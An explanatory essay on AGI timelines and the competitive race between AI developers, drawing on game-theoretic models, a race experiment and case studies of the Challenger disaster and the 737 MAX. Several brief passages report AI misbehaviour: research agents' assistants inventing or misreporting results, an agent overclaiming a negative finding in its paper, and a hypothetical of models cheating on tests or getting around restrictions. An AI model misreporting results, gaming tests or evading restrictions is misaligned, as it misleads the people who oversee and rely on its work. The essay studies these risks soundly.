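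Both graders rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one software bug. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgment. Their first ideas resembled the ones the original authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious within about ten hours. After several methods of detecting unfamiliar data had failed, one agent concluded in its paper that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead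 of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and the model failed in much the same ways. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they already doubted AI would soon improve itself to superintelligence. Stronger models have since appeared. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do AI research.

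AI's research judgment also seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study might help too, since a reviewer that reliably recognises good research could be used to train better researchers. But both papers in that study were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can recognise good research or simply reject everything.

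Human judgment will limit the pace of AI research if AI remains unable to make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet do this. AI companies may not need AI that can do open-ended research alone, because a person can choose the direction and leave the experiments to agents, which is roughly how Anthropic works now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more AI work out of each chip and shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. It treats the tasks as complements, so plentiful AI work on some can't make up for slow human work on others.

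AI might also speed up only the measurable parts of model development. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if that step needed no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think AI could accelerate sharply in programming and mathematics while progressing much more slowly in messier work, though advances in those two fields might eventually help with the messier work.

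### Is something essential missing?

Some researchers think AI struggles with open-ended work because it lacks an ability that more training with current methods won't supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models learn too little about how the physical world works to plan well in it. Marcus thinks they can't reliably apply abstract rules to unfamiliar cases. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away, partly because models don't keep learning from experience as a new employee would.

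Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to Karpathy's point. Epoch AI's researchers had leading models play a complex board game 30 times and let them keep notes on what they learned. The models did not improve, and most jobs require people to learn from experience.

But AI has repeatedly done things that critics thought its methods ruled out. In August 2024, Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason, citing a best AI score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, compared with a human average of 84%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the much harder third version two months later. Kannegieter also argued that if an AI doing research sometimes invented facts, it would build on them until its work was useless. In the Kirgis study, the agents' assistants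 invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the problem each time.

Kannegieter had said that these problems were solvable but would need new tools and more time. He was right about the tools, since companies made much of the progress with reasoning models, which OpenAI first released the following month. But the tools arrived sooner than he expected. A critic today who says AGI needs a new idea could similarly be right about that but wrong to expect a long wait.

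Estimates of how long the wait might be are mostly guesswork. The neural network AlexNet transformed image recognition in 2012, the transformer design behind today's language models appeared in 2017, and reasoning models followed in 2024. If AGI needs one more advance of that size, the gaps between these advances suggest a wait of five to ten years, but if it needs several in sequence, the wait could be decades. AI might shorten the search by testing more ideas, but it would help least if the missing ability were judging which ideas are promising.

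The failed predictions about puzzles and mathematics problems are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that current methods can't reach AGI, but those tasks don't test whether a model can learn a job over several months.

### Slow adoption

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. New technology often spreads slowly because companies have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators before they benefit.

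Whether slow adoption delays AGI depends on the definition. It makes no difference to the definitions from AI Impacts and OpenAI's Charter, which concern what AI can do. It matters a great deal for the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, and for any forecast of economic growth or unemployment. Ord's definition of transformative AI also requires faster science, which could come years after the AI is built if laboratories are slow to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly allows for lags of a few years between AI research and technological progress, but predicts that they will postpone that progress rather than prevent it.

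Slow adoption could also delay AGI itself by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. So far that revenue has grown rapidly despite the executives' answers, and AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for other businesses to adopt it. A manager who sees little change in her business therefore has only weak evidence about how soon AGI will arrive.

### A deliberate slowdown

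Governments or companies could also choose to go slower. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang opposed it.

How much a pause in development would delay AGI depends on who takes part. Suppose the leading company is on course to build AGI in 2029 and its closest rival in 2030. If the leader stops alone for three years, AGI arrives in 2030, one year later. If everyone stops for three years, it arrives around 2032, or somewhat sooner if chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep having ideas during the pause. An international ban that governments could enforce might delay AGI for decades, but a ban that missed a few well-equipped projects might barely delay it.

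A slowdown differs from the other obstacles because the people using the forecast can bring it about. A company that rushes because it assumes nobody will slow down makes a slowdown less likely.

### Months or decades?

High running costs would probably add months to a forecast of AGI around 2030, or a couple of years if prices fell slowly. A shortage of experiments would most affect the 2027 forecasts that rely on rapid self-improvement, probably pushing them back by a few years. It would barely affect forecasts that extend the old trend, since companies achieved that trend with limited computing power. Slower growth in chips, electricity or investment could also add several years.

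Only a missing idea or an enforced international slowdown is likely to add decades to the time AI takes to become capable enough for AGI. AI's poor research judgment might add a year or two if better training fixes it, but much more if it comes from lacking something current methods can't provide. Slow adoption could delay AGI by a decade or more under definitions based on profits or growth, but not at all under most others.

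The delays also affect one another. If AGI needs no new idea, it may arrive before investment has to slow, and funding limits would hardly matter. If it does need one, the search could last well into the 2030s, when computing power may be growing more slowly and experiments may be harder to pay for. A reasonable forecaster can therefore give substantial chances both to AGI arriving by 2030 and to it taking until after 2050.

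## Why would a developer accept a risk it would rather avoid?

A developer can believe that its new model needs six more months of testing and still release it now, because it expects a rival to release a similar model in the meantime. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition about this problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta say "intense competitive pressure" makes it too risky for any company to slow down alone.

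For the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5, tying for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

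The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They lowered this to about 7% if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. But only experts in the relevant area rated each risk. When the whole panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The ratings are also opinions, and they don't show how a race makes a careful developer less careful.

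### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of why a developer would accept such a risk. Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

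A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how bad it considers a rival's victory. A developer doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

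1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*.
4. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

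The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, it therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the speed a team would give up to be completely safe. With that lead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if *e* = 1 and 0.4 if *e* = 0.5.

At *e* = 0.5, the leader accepts a 60% chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.4, and the runner-up's is 0.2. If both had chosen complete safety, the leader would still have won and received 1, and the runner-up would have received 0.5. But the runner-up could then have cut its safety to just under 0.8, won the race and received almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader anticipates this, so it cuts its own safety first.

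### More rivals and more information

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous because the leading developers are closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. With *n* developers, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks from a third of μ with two developers to a sixth with five. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners, but as μ approaches zero, cutting corners decides the race and nobody takes any precautions.

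The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two developers, *e* = 1 | Five developers, *e* = 1 | Two developers, *e* = 0.5 | Five developers, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability, even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every case when developers don't know where they stand in the race. A small cut in safety then gives a developer only a slightly better chance of winning, but adds risk to every race it would have won anyway. When capabilities are public, the runner-up knows how large a cut would put it in front. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

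Adding competitors raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own capability. Adding more then lowers the risk, because only weak developers cut corners, and a weak developer is less likely to win against a larger field.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish benchmark scores and test one another's models, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table, though they still keep unreleased models secret.

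*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of companies from a different starting point. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

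### What shorter timelines change

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes how far ahead a developer is and how bad it would be to lose, but it doesn't include time. People who argue that short timelines make the race more dangerous therefore have to add assumptions about how time affects these two quantities.

A smaller lead reduces safety in the model, but a short timeline doesn't necessarily shrink a developer's lead. Although the developer has less time to build one, as is often argued, its rivals also have less time to catch up. If Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors, as METR's figures may imply, its lead is growing and it can take more precautions without falling behind.

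Another argument is that shorter timelines leave developers less time to find and repair faults. Suppose a developer is ahead by six months of normal progress and wants to spend two months testing an AI system. The test uses up a third of its lead. If everyone progresses twice as fast, a rival can close the same gap in three months, and the test uses up two-thirds. The model can include this effect by making each unit of safety reduce speed *k* times as much, which changes the leader's safety level to Δ/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, raising *k* from 1 to 2 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. The effect disappears if AI speeds up testing as much as everything else, or if AGI is near only because little work remains.

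Short timelines can also make the prize seem larger, since a company can picture the profits and power more easily if it expects AGI in two years rather than thirty. The model fixes the value of success at 1, so a larger prize matters only if it makes losing worse compared with winning. If developers come to believe that the winner will dominate everyone else, *e* might rise from 0.5 to 1, which would halve the leader's safety. But *e* need not rise if they expect the losers to share in the gains.

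*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between companies that lasts a set number of rounds. Companies earn a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A careless company moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round brings in at most 4. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and speed matters most. Spread over a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 per round, and careful companies usually do better.

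Suppose a careless company moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a probability *p* of a setback. In a short race where every company is careless, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, but companies keep only a share 1 − *p* of them. Companies as a group do better by being careful if 1.5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which is true when *p* is above 33%.

But an individual company gains more from carelessness than the group does. A careless company wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, for a total of 1.5. A careful company wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of 0.5. This gives carelessness a further threefold advantage, so careful companies prevail only if 3 × 1.5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means a risk above 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, companies that copy the most profitable strategy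 all end up careless, though they would all earn more if they were all careful.

Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would help in that middle range but could do harm below it, where rushing benefits all the companies in the race. But their measure of welfare counts only those companies, so a 30% risk that is worth taking for them could still be terrible for everyone else.

### The suicide region

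*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, won't stop developers from racing if the catastrophe would hit everyone equally. The paper, written by a finance researcher and first released in December 2025, models two players who must each decide whether to deploy AGI first.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two players deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying lowers a player's payoff by 10, and there is an 80% chance that the AI is safe. If it isn't, each player loses 500 in the catastrophe.

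- A player who deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10, or −30.
- A player who lets the rival deploy expects −0.2 × 500, or −100.

Deploying has a negative expected payoff, but it is still 70 better than letting the rival deploy. If each player instead loses 1,000 in the catastrophe, the expected payoffs become −130 for deploying and −200 for letting the rival deploy, and the difference is still 70. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

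Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values at which players deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so. In this example, beating the rival is worthwhile once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 137.5. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to 1,000 widens the region, because the upper limit rises to 262.5 while the lower limit stays the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market passes a critical size, companies may race even when AGI has a negative expected value for them.

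Fear of catastrophe can even push a player to race harder. Suppose each player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival deploy then carries an expected loss of 150, so going first is better by 120 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a developer that most fears disaster and most trusts its own precautions has the strongest reason to go first. Two rivals can both reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about being safer.

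The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the first player waits. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q* and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −100*q*, so deploying, at −30, is better only if *q* is above 30%. If the catastrophe has a payoff of −1,000, *q* has to exceed 65%, and at −10,000, 96.5%. A shared catastrophe does discourage racing, unless a player is almost sure that its rival will deploy regardless.

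Tan also compares both options at the same moment. But a rival that deploys a year later may have done another year of safety research, which would improve the expected outcome of waiting. If the delay raised the rival's chance of a safe AI from 80% to 95%, waiting would have an expected value of −25 in the original example, which is better than the −30 from deploying.

### Do customers and courts reward safety?

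In all these models, precautions slow a developer down and bring it no commercial benefit. Felstead (2025) accepts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies may have some profit motive to build safe AI if customers demand it or if the companies fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort this calculation.

How well the market rewards safety depends on the kind of fault. If a coding agent deletes a bank's files, the developer may lose the contract the same week, so preventing such faults can help a developer compete. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a small chance of a worldwide disaster, because each of them would bear only a tiny part of the harm and buying from a safer developer would barely change the risk. A company can therefore make dependable products and still spend too little on preventing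 catastrophe.

Legal liability can change the calculation even in Tan's model, because a penalty paid only by the player who deploys an unsafe AI doesn't cancel out. In the original example, going first is better by 70. A penalty for unsafe deployment has a 20% chance of applying, so a penalty of 350 is just enough to remove that advantage. This is less than the 500 each player would lose in a catastrophe, but shared losses could not remove the advantage, however large they were.

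But a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer's assets are worth only 200, its expected penalty is at most 40, so it still deploys. And no one could collect a penalty after a disaster that destroyed the courts. Tan therefore suggests making developers hand over money before they deploy, though he accepts that nobody could put up enough to cover the full cost of a global catastrophe.

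### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

Axios calls the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by rushing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both were careful. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges the common argument that one side has to build AGI because otherwise another will. The race could instead be a trust game, in which each player prefers to be careful if the other is and rushes only out of fear that the other will rush.

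Developers can face a different game depending on how dangerous rushing is. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. They share it if both are careful or both rush, but if only one rushes, it takes the whole prize. Being careful carries no risk if both do it, but if either rushes, there is some chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and leaves each developer with a payoff of −100. The table shows a developer's expected payoff when that chance is 10% and when it is 40%.

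| Developer's choice | Rival is careful (10% risk) | Rival rushes (10% risk) | Rival is careful (40% risk) | Rival rushes (40% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | −10 | 50 | −40 |
| Rush | 80 | 35 | 20 | −10 |

At 10%, a developer does better by rushing whether or not its rival rushes, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 40%, it does best to copy its rival, so this is a trust game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game at 25%. In the trust game, both developers may still rush and expect to lose 10 each, but they may also both be careful. Each should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too.

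Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) with a similar result, in which mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes the time before a race begins, whereas developers are already racing and each has to assume that its rival will keep going. That is reasonable for a developer that can't check what its rivals are doing, but less convincing if rivals say they would slow down together and someone can verify whether they do.

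The employees' petition doesn't show which game developers are in, because players in either game would gain from a slowdown that bound everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer confident that its rivals had slowed down would be tempted to cheat, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust game, it would want to slow down too, so reliable information about its rivals may be enough.

Developers who disagree about the danger may have different incentives. An executive who puts the risk at 10% would rush even if a rival were careful, while one who puts it at 40% would not. The cautious executive then has to worry about how risky the other thinks rushing is, as well as what the other wants.

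Whether rushing is an avoidable mistake also depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing is the best choice a developer can make on its own for its own aims, however bad the result is for everyone. In a trust game, a developer makes an avoidable mistake if it rushes because it wrongly assumes its rival will, when it could have found out the truth.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

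Models like these show what players would do if they followed their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people actually do. They paired volunteers recruited online, and each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

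The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback for a player who always chose Unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was proportionally lower for players who chose Unsafe less often.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win and earn about 99 units on average, even in the 90% group. If both always chose Unsafe in that group, they would average only about 7.

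Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people in the 90% group to choose Safe more often than people in the 60% group. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing early results, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

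An exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. People also often copy one another in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes this result more believable. But the link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in another regression that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

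The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the analysis that supports it most, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). This result was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

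Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. It also can't show that a rival's unsafe choice caused the participant's response, because each decision depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

The participants were also very different from the people who run AI companies. Their average age was 28, 44% were from South Africa, and they competed anonymously for a £2 prize in a session of about 20 minutes. Their setbacks harmed nobody else. Executives have boards, lawyers and reputations that may make them more careful, but they also have far more to gain, and some believe the future depends on who wins. Executives can also talk to their rivals, which the participants could not. The experiment makes it more plausible that unsafe choices spread by imitation even when nobody has investors to satisfy, but it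 can't be used to estimate how often executives would make them.

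## How do time pressure and rivalry distort judgment?

A developer that cuts its testing short because a rival will certainly release anyway may be making the best choice it can. But people in a race can also misjudge their situation. They may underestimate a fault, overestimate the harm from a delay, or race against a rival who has already stopped. Such mistakes can happen even when the incentives favour caution, and better judgment could prevent them. Psychologists and historians have offered several explanations, though popular accounts overstate how consistent the experimental results are.

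### Narrowed attention under threat

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations change in similar ways when something vital to them is threatened. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people nearer the top. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. A company that has always responded to a rival by releasing its next model sooner would do so again, with less discussion.

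Relying on familiar responses isn't always harmful. They often work when conditions have changed only a little, and fail when conditions have changed so much that past experience no longer applies. People who blame a threat on an outside enemy and expect to win tend to support their leaders more and dissent less, while those who blame their own organisation or expect to lose tend to do the opposite. The AI employees' petition about competitive pressure suggests that rivalry has not silenced dissent at their companies.

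Staw and his co-authors built the theory by reviewing earlier research, much of it from the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies did not all use "threat" in the same sense. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* later tested predictions about how organisations act and found that threats had the expected effects while opportunities did not. But DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory in *Old Habits Die Hard* and concluded that researchers often apply it loosely and still don't know under what conditions it holds.

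A direct test went against the claim that control moves upward. For *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) recruited 78 students at a US Navy technical school. Each worked with a partner he saw only on video, who appeared to be either a lieutenant or an ordinary seaman. The student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's answer and then gave a final one. The patterns had no right answer, and the partner usually disagreed. To create stress, the experimenters told some students that tear gas would enter the room and that only their own score would count for the team.

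| How often the student kept his own answer after a disagreement | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Partner outranked him | 57% | 41% |
| He outranked his partner | 73% | 60% |

Students who outranked their partners and students who didn't both became more willing to change their minds, by similar amounts. If stress shifted control to higher-ranked people, the students who outranked their partners should have become more stubborn.

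However, the experiment showed every student his partner's answer automatically. In a real organisation, a junior employee has to speak up first, and stress may make that harder. Driskell and Salas cite a 1971 study in which airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. A chief executive under pressure might therefore be more willing than usual to listen but hear less from junior staff.

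There is better evidence that hurry narrows attention. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, asked people to choose between a gamble and a sure amount with the same expected value. The screen described the sure amount either as a gain (keep 18 of your 60 points) or as a loss (lose 42 of them). With unlimited time, people gambled on 52% of trials with the gain wording and 64% with the loss wording. With one second to choose, they gambled on 34% and 64%. Hurry increased the effect of a meaningless difference in wording from 12 percentage points to 30.

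An eye tracker showed how this happened. Participants in a hurry decided after a single look on 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had no time limit, and they rarely chose an option they had not looked at. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, a 2026 study, also found that hurried people searched less and responded more to wording. But the 2021 experiment's main analysis included only 40 people, and some earlier studies found that time pressure reduced the effect of wording. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on whether people see pictures or text.

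Time pressure does not reliably make people take more risks. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the results and reduced it in the other 61.5%. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, people who learned about gambles by trying them out tried fewer when rushed, but took no more risk overall. According to *Risk, time pressure and selection effects*, many of these experiments also have a selection problem because a large share of participants miss the deadline. If slow, careful people drop out of the results, time pressure can appear to have changed behaviour when it only changed whose choices were counted.

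*Group interaction and group decision-making* describes an experiment in which groups chose between two drugs. Their combined information favoured one, but what each member initially knew favoured the other. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when the members began with a strong preference for the wrong drug. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, cites a 1999 experiment in which hurried groups solved this kind of problem better than groups with plenty of time, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

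The more modest finding, that hurried people look at less information before they choose, probably applies to an executive deciding about a release, but these percentages don't, because she has weeks rather than one second. The effect would matter most in a leadership team whose members already agree that they should launch.

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked in the late 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND's analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have enough long-range missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent such an attack, and he and a colleague did not join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. The belief about Soviet missiles was false, and Army and Navy analysts already doubted it.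 RAND's managers could have asked a few people to test it.

RAND doesn't fit the second half of the theory, though. Junior analysts argued bluntly with their seniors, which Ellsberg loved about the place. But the analysts didn't debate whether the Soviet missiles were coming, although they debated everything else.

### Growing used to warning signs

People can also receive a warning in full but gradually stop seeing it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

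The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that it had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they reasoned the same way, and each level of damage they accepted became the standard for judging the next. Vaughan argues that this could happen without anyone breaking a rule, and that the managers sincerely believed the joint was safe enough to fly. If she is right, they made a mistake rather than knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

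In January 1985, a year before the Challenger accident, a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), and engineers later found that gas had blown past the first sealing ring. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, wrote to his managers that a failed joint could cost lives. On the evening before the Challenger launch, with a forecast well below freezing, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected, and four senior Thiokol managers then withdrew the advice, though any of them could have refused. NASA's top launch officials could have postponed the flight, but according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, nobody told them about the dispute.

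Strong evidence that cold contributed to ring damage was also available that night. The engineers had plotted temperature only for flights with damaged rings, and one of those had launched at 75°F, so cold did not look like the cause. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights launched below 66°F had damage, compared with three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Someone could have worked that out in an hour, although no earlier flight showed how the rings would behave near freezing.

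The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had a 12% chance of disaster, there would be a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row. But a safe record is still some evidence, and engineers can't stop flying over every unexpected scratch. This makes Vaughan's idea hard to test, because investigators look for normalized faults after a disaster, and nobody counts the ones that never hurt anyone. A second example also comes from NASA, which had grown used to foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

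An AI developer could likewise come to accept models that cheat on tests or get around restrictions if no serious harm resulted. A safe record would be even weaker evidence of safety than it was for NASA, because the shuttle flew with much the same joint each time, while each new model can do things the previous one could not. But a developer can run a new model through thousands of trials before releasing it, which NASA could not do with a shuttle.

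### Holding to a rival's deadline

In December 2010 Airbus began selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft. Then, in July 2011, American Airlines, which for years had bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. The next month Boeing launched the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on a design from the 1960s and could be ready by 2017.

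The new engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. It acted on a reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report and other investigations established who knew about the danger:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four.
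- In late 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable.
- In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful. It also got permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
- In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but let the planes keep flying.
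- In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

Boeing's programme managers could have made MCAS compare readings from the two sensors the plane already had, as it does now. The FAA could have grounded the plane after the first crash.

Matching the A320neo quickly was a reasonable commercial decision. The mistakes came later, when Boeing protected the promises it had made to win orders. One promise was that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they did, which would be $300 million on an order of 300 planes. Protecting that promise was a bad decision by Boeing's own financial aims. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, so paying Southwest would have been worthwhile if it had lowered the chance of such a grounding by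 1.5 percentage points. Other airlines would have wanted compensation too, but a reduction of 7.5 points would have justified paying five times as much.

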